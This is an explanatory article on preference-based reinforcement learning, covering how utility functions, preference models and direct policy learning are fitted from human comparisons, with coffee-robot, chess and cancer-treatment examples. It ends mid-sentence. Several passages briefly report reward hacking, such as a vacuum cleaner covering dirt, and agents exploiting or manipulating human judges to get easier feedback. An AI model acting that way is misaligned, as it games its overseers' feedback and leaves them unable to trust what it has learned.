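# Learning from comparisons: fitting a utility function, modelling preferences, or learning a policy directly

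## The problem of learning from comparisons and three ways to solve it

In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to behave from judgments about which of two behaviours is better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a formula that gives the agent a numerical reward for what it does, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. When nobody can write a good formula, a person can often still pick the better of two attempts. An algorithm can turn such picks into a way of acting by more than one method. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the existing algorithms by what they learn from the comparisons: a way of acting, a model that predicts further comparisons, or a numerical utility. Developers faced a related choice when they began to train language models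 on human comparisons.

### States, actions and rewards

Consider a robot that carries a cup of coffee from a kitchen counter to a desk. Its *state* is where it stands and whether it has spilled anything, and its *actions* are the moves it can make from that state. Two routes lead to the desk. The short one takes three steps and crosses a cable, where the robot spills coffee one time in ten. The long one takes seven steps and is safe. Suppose the robot chooses a route at the counter and cannot change it afterwards.

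A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. We can describe this robot's policy with a single number, the probability p that it sets out on the long route. When the robot follows a policy, it produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. These terms also apply to language models. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) describes a text-generating model as a policy whose actions produce a piece of text, so the policy gives a probability for each response to a prompt.

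The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function δ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function r. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. An optimal policy has the highest expected return.

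Suppose the designer gives the robot −1 for each step, +10 for reaching the desk and −30 for a spill, with no discounting. The long route returns 10 − 7 = 3. The short route returns 7 − 3 = 4, where the 3 is the expected penalty for a spill, so the robot should cross the cable. With −50 for a spill, the short route returns only 2, and the robot should go round. The two routes are equal at −40. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on whether a spill is as bad as 30 steps or 50, which the designer has no obvious way of knowing.

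### Why numerical rewards are hard to write

Wirth and colleagues give four reasons for the difficulty. The first is *reward hacking*, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner that earns its reward when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. The second is *reward shaping*. A reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define it, and designers struggle to balance the two. The coffee robot might wander for a long time before it first reached the desk, but small bonuses for getting closer could teach it to collect bonuses instead of reaching the desk. Third, the agent should avoid some outcomes no matter what. These seem to call for an infinite negative reward, which breaks the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, a task with several objectives requires the designer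 to weigh them against each other, and nobody may know the right weights.

A simulation of cancer treatment shows the last two difficulties together. *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng, 2009) simulated 1,000 patients, each of whom received six monthly doses of chemotherapy. A higher dose shrank the tumour but raised toxicity. The rewards were 15, 5, 0, −5 and −60, with 15 for a cure and −60 for a death. The paper explains the large penalty by noting that overall survival is the primary endpoint of most late-stage trials. That is a good reason for a large penalty, but not for choosing exactly 60, which makes one death cancel four cures.

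An infinite penalty for death would have given every policy an expected return of minus infinity, because every simulated patient has some chance of dying each month whatever the dose. The algorithm could not then have distinguished a good treatment from a bad one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how other numbers would change the treatments their method recommended.

Three years later, in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues used the same simulation but replaced the numbers with comparisons. They called the −60 "rather arbitrary" and noted that the original approach required four threshold values and eight utility scores. Under their rule, a course of treatment that the patient survives is better than one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both courses, one is at least as good as the other when its peak toxicity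 is no higher and its final tumour is no larger. If one course has the lower toxicity and the other the smaller tumour, the two are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Two courses that both end in death are also incomparable.

This rule doesn't require anyone to assign a numerical value to a death or to decide how much toxicity a given reduction in tumour size is worth. It still contains medical judgments, for instance that survival comes before everything else and that peak toxicity matters rather than average toxicity.

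Comparisons also have an advantage over demonstrations, another common substitute for rewards, because a judge need not be able to perform the task well. However, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report a continuing debate over how far human feedback solves the problem of misaligned objectives. Reward hacking can still occur, because an agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of the reward designer's. It may also learn to manipulate the judge into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy.

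### A decision process without rewards

Wirth and colleagues formalize the problem as a *Markov decision process with preferences*. It has the usual states, actions, transition function δ and discount factor γ, as well as a distribution μ over starting states. It replaces the reward function with ρ, where ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the judge prefers trajectory τ₁ to trajectory τ₂. This is a probability because judges err and may answer differently when they see the same pair twice. The learner does not know ρ and has only a finite set ζ of comparisons that the judge has made according to ρ.

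Many algorithms simplify this further by ignoring the judge's errors or by assuming that the judge always strictly prefers one of the two trajectories, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁). The second assumption excludes incomparable pairs like those in the cancer example.

The learner's goal is a policy that complies as well as possible with ζ. In the survey's definition, a policy satisfies the comparison τ₁ ≻ τ₂ if it is more likely to produce τ₁ than τ₂. The probability of producing a trajectory is a product:

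Pr(τ) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × δ(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × δ(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. The learner controls only these factors, and the environment determines the rest.

Suppose a judge watches the robot make two trips. In trajectory A it takes the long route and delivers a full cup. In trajectory B it takes the short route, over the cable, and spills. The judge prefers A. If the robot takes the long route with probability p, it produces A with probability p and B with probability 0.1 × (1 − p), because only one short trip in ten ends in a spill. At p = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.09. This policy satisfies the comparison because it makes A more likely than B, even though it sends the robot over the cable nine times in ten.

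Wirth and colleagues note that satisfying the condition is typically not enough, because the difference can be tiny. They therefore restate the goal as making the difference as large as possible. For the robot, the difference is 1.1p − 0.1, which is greatest at p = 1. When there are many comparisons, some of which may contradict each other, the learner assigns each one a loss and minimizes a weighted sum of the losses. Comparisons involving dangerous trajectories might deserve more weight where accidents are a concern, but all the algorithms the survey covers weight every comparison equally.

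### Scoring options and comparing them

The survey's division of algorithms builds on an older distinction from *preference learning*, the branch of machine learning that deals with data about preferences. *Preference Learning* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2010) traces two ways of modelling preferences to the literature on choice and decision theory. The first is a *utility function*, which gives each option a number. The learner treats each comparison as a constraint that the better option must score higher, and looks for a function that satisfies as many constraints as it can. The second is a *preference relation*, which specifies which options are preferred to which, without giving them numbers. A learner can approximate this relation with a *preference model*, a function that takes two options and predicts which one the judge prefers. Each comparison can serve directly as a training example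 for this model.

Utility functions and preference models differ in what they can represent. A utility function gives each option a single number, so any two options can be compared, and if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. It therefore cannot represent incomparable options or a *preference cycle*, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A preference model can represent both. However, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier note that a learned preference model may make inconsistent predictions when the learner needs a ranking, and that extracting a ranking from them can be computationally hard.

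Preference relations with degrees attached are also strictly more general than rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) uses a preference margin M(x, y), a number that is positive when x is better than y. Any reward function r gives such a margin by subtraction, M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). But a margin can come from a reward function only if M(x, z) = M(x, y) + M(y, z) for every three options. A judge who prefers x to y by 1 and y to z by 1 would then have to prefer x to z by exactly 2, and real preferences need not meet this condition.

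### One comparison, three routes

The survey distinguishes algorithms by whether they learn a utility function, a model of preferences, or a policy from comparisons. The judge's preference for A over B can illustrate all three. In this example, the robot starts with p = 0.5, choosing between the routes at random.

A learner that fits a utility function first needs a form for it. Suppose each step subtracts c from the utility and each spill subtracts k. Trajectory A then scores −7c and trajectory B scores −3c − k, so A scores higher only if k is greater than 4c. The learner picks values that meet this condition. In a second stage, it looks for the policy with the highest expected utility, often by ordinary reinforcement learning with the fitted utility in place of the missing reward. This one comparison does not determine the best policy, because k = 10c and k = 50c both fit the judge's answer,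 but the best policy is to cross the cable if k = 10c and to go round it if k = 50c. It would be more informative to ask the judge to compare the short trip with a spill to a 43-step detour without one, because the answer depends on whether k exceeds 40c, the point at which the best route changes.

A learner that fits a preference model trains a classifier to predict which of two actions is better in a given state, without estimating utilities. Here, the classifier learns from a comparison in which a trajectory beginning with the long route beat one beginning with the short route. In each state, the policy takes the action predicted to win the most pairwise comparisons. After this one comparison the robot takes the long route, but later comparisons may well reverse that. Nine in ten short trips end without a spill, so if the judge prefers a quick delivery without a spill to a slow one, the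 short route will win most of the pairs.

In *direct policy learning*, the learner changes p itself, raising it from 0.5 so that A becomes more likely relative to B, without fitting a cost or a classifier. The robot needs only this one adjustment, but a realistic policy has many parameters, so the learner has to search for settings that make preferred trajectories more common.

Wirth and colleagues call both the utility function and the preference model *surrogates*, because the learner fits them first and then derives a policy from them. Direct policy learning uses no surrogate. In all three approaches, the robot can use its new policy to produce more trajectories for the judge to compare, or it can learn in a single pass over a fixed set of comparisons.

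All three learners must solve *credit assignment*, which means working out which states or actions in a trajectory caused the judge to prefer it. Trajectories A and B differ in their route, their length and the spill, and the judge did not say which of these mattered. The utility function above attributes the preference to the spill, because under its form steps can only count against A. The preference model attributes it to the first action. The direct learner makes the whole of B less likely, including the bad luck at the cable.

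Other divisions are possible. *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary 2013 survey by Wirth and Fürnkranz, divides approaches into only two classes, value-based approaches, which assign numbers to policies, and relational approaches, which compare policies without numbers. The later survey divided the value-based algorithms between preference models and utility functions, and placed the relational ones under direct policy learning. The term "preference model" also varies in meaning. Hüllermeier and Słowiński use it loosely, to cover both surrogates, whereas the later survey uses it only for a model that takes two options at once.

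The three approaches have received unequal attention since 2017. According to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, more recent work has concentrated on learning a utility function, which usually serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. A neural network used this way is called a *reward model*. The approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it became widely known through its use in training ChatGPT. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that almost no one used direct policy learning for a long time. Interest in it revived mainly with the fine-tuning of language models, where direct preference optimization fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

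## What is compared: actions, states, trajectories or whole policies

The judge in the coffee example compared two complete trips. A judge can also compare two actions in the same state, two states, or two whole policies. Each kind of comparison divides the work differently between the judge, who has to know which option is better, and the algorithm, which has to turn the answer into behaviour.

### Actions and states in chess

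Chess commentators routinely compare both actions and states, since a move is an action and a position is a state. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the standard symbols they use, which include six marks for moves, from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move, and a scale for positions, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. In one annotated game, the commentator gives Black's thirteenth move, queen to g6, a single question mark. Of the alternatives, the commentator marks a pawn move to a5 as dubious and a knight capture on c2 as a blunder. The pawn move is therefore better than the queen move, which is better than the capture.

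An action comparison like this applies in only one state, and it is demanding for the judge, who has to foresee how the game will go after each move. Wirth and colleagues point out that if the judge can do this, taking the most preferred action in every state already gives the best long-term outcome, so the algorithm only has to generalize to states the judge has not seen.

Comparing actions causes problems when the judge considers only immediate merit. Suppose a beginner prefers winning a pawn to castling. The algorithm cannot infer from this whether the pawn is worth an exposed king twenty moves later, because the beginner has not weighed a gain in one position against a loss in another. The answer also doesn't show whether the judge was thinking one move ahead or to the end of the game.

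A state comparison is more informative than an action comparison because it relates distant parts of the game to each other. The judge no longer has to compare moves but must still estimate how play would continue from each position. The algorithm needs a model of where each action leads so that it can choose the action with the best expected next state. If the judge rates states only by their immediate worth, the algorithm cannot determine whether one visit to an excellent state is better than many visits to a good one.

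In chess, marks for moves and marks for positions are not interchangeable. A very good move can leave a poor position when it is the only way to avoid immediate defeat, and a move that misses a checkmate can be bad even though the position after it is good. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore treat a move's mark as a judgment of the play that follows it, and a position's mark as a judgment of the moves that led to it.

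### Trajectories and whole policies

Trajectory comparisons require the least from the judge, who can watch two complete attempts and say which turned out better without predicting anything. Wirth and colleagues call them the most general and most widely used kind. The algorithm must instead solve credit assignment, which means working out which actions led to the better or worse outcome. A player may lose a forty-move game through a single blunder, and the result alone does not show which move it was.

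An algorithm can avoid this problem by scoring each trajectory as a whole, using a few summary features such as the share of time a robot spent in each region. More often, it assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores. It can then use many comparisons between overlapping trajectories to separate good steps from bad ones. This works only if the judge's view of a step depends only on the state and action that the algorithm records. That condition fails if, for example, the judge takes into account that the coffee has gone cold but the robot's recorded state covers only position and spills.

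Wirth and Fürnkranz instead looked at states that occur in both trajectories and estimated how likely each action taken there was to have caused the preference. They later assumed that every step contributes equally to the outcome, which reduced the number of comparisons needed. This assumption is false in many tasks, such as chess, where one blunder can decide the game.

Different starting states make credit assignment even harder. If one game began from a strong position and the other from a weak one, the judge may prefer the first because of its starting position rather than how it was played. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such pairs.

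Because a judge cannot inspect a whole policy directly, the algorithm runs two policies, shows the judge pairs of the resulting trajectories, and counts how often each policy wins. The verdict applies to each policy as a whole, so there is no credit assignment problem. Chance still makes the comparisons ambiguous, since a single pair of trips by the coffee robot may or may not include a spill. The method also requires a lot of judging, because every new pair of policies needs fresh comparisons.

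### Rewriting one kind of comparison as another

Formally, all action and state comparisons are trajectory comparisons. Saying that a₁ is better than a₂ in state s means preferring the one-step trajectory (s, a₁) to (s, a₂). But the judge's answer usually also depended on assumptions about later play, which these one-step trajectories don't record.

The two surveys rewrite state comparisons differently, which shows how much depends on that assumption. In 2013 Wirth and Fürnkranz took "s₁ is better than s₂" to mean that every action in s₁ is better than every action in s₂. But in some chess positions White can force checkmate and can also blunder away the queen. A commentator will prefer such a position to a level one, yet the blunder is surely worse than a sound move in the level position. The 2017 survey requires only that the optimal action in s₁ be better than every action in s₂. This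 handles the chess example but assumes optimal play, which is what the algorithm is meant to learn.

Fürnkranz and colleagues instead derive comparisons of actions from comparisons of trajectories, and make the assumption about later behaviour explicit. To compare two actions in a state, their algorithm simulates taking each one and then following a given policy to the end. These simulations are called *roll-outs*. The judge compares the resulting trajectories and does not need to know what optimal play would look like. Which action is preferred therefore depends on the policy used in the roll-outs. In chess, for example, a queen sacrifice that wins with exact play will look like a blunder if a weak player finishes the game. The algorithm therefore has to repeat the comparisons as its policy improves.

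### From trajectories to policies

A judge who can rank every trajectory has not necessarily ranked the policies, because one policy can produce many trajectories. Wirth and Fürnkranz list several ways to rank policies from ranked trajectories, and the coffee robot example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the judge ranks a short trip without a spill above a long trip, and a long trip above a short trip with a spill.

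Under *strict dominance*, one policy is better than another only if everything it might produce is better than everything the other might produce. Neither route is better than the other by this criterion. The criterion suits a world without chance, where each policy produces one trajectory from each starting state. If policies give every action a nonzero probability, no policy is better than any other.

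*Stochastic dominance* is less strict. One policy dominates another if, for every trajectory τ, it is at least as likely to produce a trajectory at least as good as τ. The long route always produces a result at least as good as a long trip, while the short route does so with probability 0.9. But the short route has a 0.9 chance of a quick, clean delivery and the long route has none, so neither dominates.

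A third criterion is the *probability of winning*, which ranks one policy above another if its trajectory is more often the better of the two when both are run. The short route wins nine times in ten, and it would still win however bad the tenth trip was. This criterion can also produce cycles among policies. *Expected utility* does account for how bad the tenth trip is, but only by assigning numbers to the trajectories, so the answer again depends on whether a spill is worse than 40 steps.

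Stochastic dominance normally requires a complete ranking of outcomes. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to allow incomparable trajectories, as in their cancer example, so they adopted Massey's 1987 generalization. In their illustration, trajectory A is the worst, D is the best, and B and C lie between them but are incomparable with each other. One policy produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and the other with probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. For each trajectory, the test adds up the probability of that trajectory or a better one.

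| Result | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as A (any of the four) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| At least as good as B (B or D) | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| At least as good as C (C or D) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| At least as good as D (D only) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first policy is never behind, so it dominates, and this result doesn't require ranking B against C. Two of the other criteria also favour the first policy. If each policy runs once, the first wins with probability 0.61 and loses with probability 0.10, and the remaining cases are ties or incomparable pairs. Any utilities that respect the order also give the first policy the higher expected value. Strict dominance fails because the first policy sometimes produces A while the second sometimes produces D.

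The agreement is not guaranteed. Suppose A is the death of a patient, D is a full recovery, and B and C are two kinds of partial recovery, neither ranked above the other. One treatment policy produces A or D with equal probability, and another produces B or C with equal probability. The first scores 0.5 on "at least B", "at least C" and "at least D", and the second scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first policy therefore dominates by this test, even though it kills half the patients and the second kills none. The test misses this difference because it doesn't compare the policies on the set "B or C or D", meaning anything better than death. Massey's approach allows a larger family of sets, and Fürnkranz and colleagues present theirs as one reasonable choice.

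The relation between policies is transitive under two technical conditions, which rules out cycles. But it leaves many pairs of policies unranked, so there may be several undominated policies instead of a single best one. An action counts as optimal in a state if at least one undominated policy takes it there.

### Do people judge by summed reward or by regret?

So far the judge has seen complete trajectories. Many systems show only a *segment*, a stretch cut from a longer trajectory. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked non-experts to compare pairs of segments from Atari games and simulated robot movement. Because a segment can end before its consequences appear, the ambiguity between immediate and long-term merit returns. Their method, like most later work, assumes that people judge by the reward collected inside the segment:

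Pr(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(sum of rewards in σ₁ − sum of rewards in σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are segments, and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so a difference of zero gives a probability of one half. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, with summed reward as the utility.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubted that people judge segments by their summed rewards. In one example, the goal is to reach a target quickly and every step has a reward of −1. A two-step segment that moves towards the target and one that moves away from it both sum to −2, so a model based on summed rewards gives each an equal chance of being chosen. Most people would presumably choose the one that makes progress. In another example, the summed rewards favour a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit over a car that escapes a crash with a scrape.

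They proposed that people judge by *regret*, the amount by which a segment's decisions fall short of optimal ones. Let V*(s) be the expected return from state s under optimal behaviour, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a first and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps. An optimal step adds nothing, and a mistake adds whatever it cost. When chance plays no part, the sum simplifies to

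regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end)).

The segment that moves towards the target has a regret of 0, and the one that moves away has a regret of 4, because it wastes two steps and needs two more to undo them. Subtracting the value of the starting state also distinguishes a good performance from a lucky start, which Wirth and colleagues thought no algorithm could do.

The two accounts differ sharply when outcomes depend on chance. With the original reward of −30 for a spill, the coffee robot's short route was better by 1 on average. Suppose the long trip A has a summed reward of 3, and the short trip B, which includes a spill, has −23. A judge who sums rewards will almost certainly choose A. A judge who goes by regret is more likely to choose B despite the spill, because B has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 1. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions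 or results, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use.

To see what people do in practice, the researchers recruited subjects online and taught them to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination added 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracted 50. Each move subtracted 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, while coins added 1 and roadblocks subtracted 1. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 subjects.

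They scored each account by its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the account assigns higher probability to people's answers. A coin flip scores 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57. This means that summed reward gave a typical answer a probability of about 54%, and regret about 57%. Regret clearly did better, but neither account predicts individual answers well. More direct support for the main idea comes from pairs with the same difference in summed reward, where people still tended to favour the segment that improved the van's prospects more.

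With fewer than about a hundred comparisons, rewards fitted under the regret assumption also led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards fitted under the summed-reward assumption. With larger sets, both kinds of fitted reward always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward learner, because without it that learner had done worse than random driving.

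Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons by regret determine which policies are optimal, while comparisons by summed reward may not. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons of summed reward between segments of equal length. But if the reward was −1 per step, it becomes +1, and an agent that should reach the target quickly would instead get the most reward by never reaching it.

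### What a learner gets if people judge by regret

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that if people judge by regret, methods that assume summed reward have worked well because they learn a different useful quantity and treat it as reward. These methods fit a number to every step so that the sums explain the comparisons. When people judge by regret, the number that fits is the *optimal advantage*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other. An agent that has learned it can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state, without a second stage of reinforcement learning.

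If the learner has found the advantage exactly, treating it as a reward wastes effort but does no harm. The best available action always earns 0, so the best possible total from any state is 0, and the optimal policies stay the same. Reinforcement learning is even faster with the advantage than with the true reward, because each action's immediate score already includes its later consequences.

Small errors in the fitted numbers are dangerous when the numbers are used as a reward. The comparisons do not fix their overall level, so the best actions may score slightly above or below zero. If the coffee robot earns +0.1 for each of its best steps, and some of these steps form a loop, it will circle forever instead of delivering. If every loop loses points, the agent will hurry to end the task even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing agents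 that used the fitted numbers as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of them, whether the best loop's total score was positive or negative correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task at zero reward brought the numbers closer to the right level but did not fully correct them.

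### Challenges and follow-up studies

Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes that the judge knows what optimal behaviour is. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. This person prefers the segment in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes preferences reflect regret, and knows that the grid does not wrap, will conclude that something valuable lies on the left.

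They propose that people judge a segment by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards in the segment plus the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The learner fits the rewards and the estimates separately. If a chess player keeps choosing segments that capture the queen, the learner can then infer that the player wants to win and thinks capturing the queen helps, rather than that the player wants queens for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice.

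Marklund and Van Roy proved that, under two axioms about how preferences between segments relate to preferences about the long run, any reward recovered this way expresses what the person wants. The method also works if people just sum rewards, since the estimates of the future can all be zero. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, it recovered the same reward from two artificial judges who shared a goal, though only one believed the grid wrapped around. But it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of 0.1, and no human subjects took part. Showing judges pairs of segments that end in the same state speeds up learning, because the estimates of the future cancel out.

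The human evidence since 2022 comes from an overlapping team and mostly from the same delivery game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found again that people lean towards regret when nobody steers them, but that training can change this. Ten subjects were trained to add up rewards and ten to calculate regret, and both groups moved significantly towards the rule they had learned. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted answers significantly towards summed reward, but asking about "better decision-making" produced no significant shift towards regret.

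The original 2022 study could not distinguish judging decisions by regret from judging results together with future prospects, because the two are equivalent in a game without chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that sent the van to random places, and tried a question meant to draw attention to results and prospects, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. With ten subjects per group, this is weak evidence that people judge decisions and not luck. There is much stronger evidence that people don't judge segments by summed reward alone, because they plainly take into account where a segment leaves the agent.

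### Two responses to one prompt

Two responses from a language model can be compared as actions or as trajectories. If each entire response is treated as one action, the state is the conversation so far, and the next state includes the user's reply. There is then no need to assign credit within a response, but the person comparing them has to decide how far ahead to look. For example, a clarifying question may be worse than an immediate answer as a single message but better for the conversation as a whole.

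Knox and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that the usual training method fits a reward to single responses and then maximizes it as though each response ended the conversation. Whether this is short-sighted for a chatbot depends on how people judge the responses. If they judge by regret, the fitted number is an advantage, which already accounts for the later conversation, so choosing the response with the highest number is correct.

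In the second reading, each action adds one *token*, a word or piece of a word, and the response is a trajectory. Credit assignment is a problem again, since the person did not say which words made the response better. The usual training method gives no reward until the last token, so reinforcement learning has to work out how much each earlier token contributed. If the task ends with the response, summed reward and regret predict the same answer from the person, because both trajectories start from the same prompt, adding a token involves no chance, and nothing follows the end.

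## Fitting a utility function and then maximizing it

The first stage, fitting the utility function, is a statistical problem that requires estimating how reliable each of the judge's answers is. The second stage, maximizing the function, is ordinary optimization, but it can turn small errors in the fitted utilities into bad behaviour.

### The loop

Wirth and colleagues describe a loop that most of these methods share:

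1. The agent follows its current policy from several starting states and records the trajectories.
2. The algorithm picks a pair of trajectories and asks the judge which is better.
3. It fits a utility function U to all the comparisons collected so far.
4. It changes the policy to raise the expected value of U.
5. It goes back to step 1 with the new policy.

The algorithm has to keep collecting comparisons because the early ones cover only early behaviour. If the coffee robot's first trips all end in the kitchen, the judge's answers give no information about the rest of the route. The algorithm usually pairs a new trajectory with the best one so far, to avoid collecting comparisons of behaviour the robot no longer shows.

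Because U changes from round to round, a policy that looked like an improvement under one version may look poor under the next. Most algorithms carry on from the current policy. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) instead rescores every earlier policy under the new U and starts the next improvement from the best one.

### Utility differences

Most algorithms use a linear utility. The designer describes each trajectory τ by a list of numbers ψ(τ), its *features*, and the learner fits a weight for each feature. If θ is the list of weights, the utility is θᵀψ(τ), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. When the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, the fit depends only on the difference

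d = θᵀ(ψ(τ₁) − ψ(τ₂)),

which should be positive.

For the coffee robot, the features could be the number of steps and the number of spills. The long trip A has features (7, 0) and the short trip B has (3, 1), so the difference is (4, −1). With weights of −c for a step and −k for a spill, d = k − 4c. This is positive when k is greater than 4c, the condition we found earlier.

Any feature that has the same value in both trajectories cancels out. Both trips reach the desk, so comparing them gives no evidence about how much reaching the desk is worth. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this makes learning harder than it is with ordinary rewards. Mistakes in both trajectories count against the agent, but it learns only from the difference between them.

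### Penalizing a wrong order

Most algorithms fit θ by minimizing a loss that varies with d, rather than the number of comparisons for which d is not positive. That number is hard to optimize, and it is the same for a tiny violation as for a huge one. Many different weights may also satisfy all the comparisons, some by meaninglessly small differences.

The *ranking SVM* (for "support vector machine", a standard classification method) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − d). The loss is zero if the better trajectory scores at least 1 higher than the worse one, and otherwise equals the shortfall. The method also penalizes large weights, because otherwise the learner could turn any positive difference into a margin of 1 by scaling up θ.

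The Gaussian, or *probit*, likelihood models the judge's errors. It assumes that the judge perceives the utility of each trajectory with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The difference between the two perceived utilities then has a standard deviation of √2σ, so the judge prefers τ₁ with probability Φ(d / (√2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The learner looks for the θ that makes the judge's actual answers most probable, which is the same as minimizing the sum of −log(probability) over those answers.

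The logistic likelihood, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐᵈ), has a similar shape. m sets how steeply the probability rises with d, and m = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Its tails are heavier than the Gaussian's, so it gives a higher probability to an answer that contradicts a large difference. The table shows the value of each loss for one comparison, with √2σ = 1 and m = 1.

| Utility difference d | Hinge | Gaussian | Logistic |
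|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.02 |

At d = −4, the judge has chosen a trajectory that scores much lower under U than the other one. The Gaussian loss is then so large that a single careless click can distort the whole fit. Christiano and colleagues reduced the effect of such clicks even further than the logistic loss does. They assumed that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question is, which makes the probability of the judge's choice 0.9 × logistic(d) + 0.05. The loss from any single answer is then at most −log 0.05, or about 3.

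Wirth compared the hinge and logistic losses on human judgments from annotated chess games. He used comparisons derived from the annotations to fit 16 weights in a chess program's evaluation function, then had the resulting programs play each other, 200 games per pairing. The logistic version played substantially better than the hinge version, but not as well as the program with its original, hand-tuned function.

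Noise in the annotations seems to explain much of this. When commentators had given two positions neighbouring marks, the hand-tuned function agreed with their ordering only 61% to 69% of the time. When one mark meant a decisive advantage for White and the other a decisive advantage for Black, it agreed 83% of the time. Disagreements were therefore more common between positions of similar worth, as the logistic likelihood assumes, but they still occurred at the extremes. The hand-tuned function can also be wrong, but when Wirth removed every comparison that disagreed with it, both losses recovered a function as good as the original, even from a tenth of the data.

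### Recovering utilities from probabilities

Suppose a judge compares three trips, X, Y and Z, with utilities 0, ln 2 and ln 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, we can raise e to each utility, which gives 1, 2 and 4, and read off the probabilities:

Pr(Y ≻ X) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

Pr(Z ≻ Y) = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3

Pr(Z ≻ X) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 4/5

The learner has to infer the utilities from the judge's answers. If the judge prefers Y to X two times in three, the odds are 2 to 1, and under this model the logarithm of the odds is the utility difference. So U(Y) − U(X) = ln 2. The odds for Z over Y are also 2 to 1, so U(Z) − U(Y) = ln 2. If the learner sets U(X) to 0, U(Y) is ln 2, about 0.69, and U(Z) is ln 4, about 1.39.

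This calculation didn't use the comparison of Z with X, so that comparison can serve as a check. Odds multiply along a chain, so the model predicts odds of 4 to 1 for Z over X, or a probability of 4/5. Suppose the judge actually preferred Z to X nine times in ten. No three utilities would then fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the judge made each comparison equally often, the most likely utilities would be about 0.9 apart for adjacent options. They would give probabilities of 71% for each adjacent pair and 86% for Z over X, compared with true figures of 67% and 90%. Judges whose preferences form a cycle depart from the model even further.

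A successful check is weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular. A Gaussian model fitted to the two probabilities of 2/3 predicts 80.6% for Z over X, and distinguishing that from the logistic model's 80% would take tens of thousands of comparisons.

Now add 10 to every utility. Each exponential is multiplied by e¹⁰, and this factor cancels:

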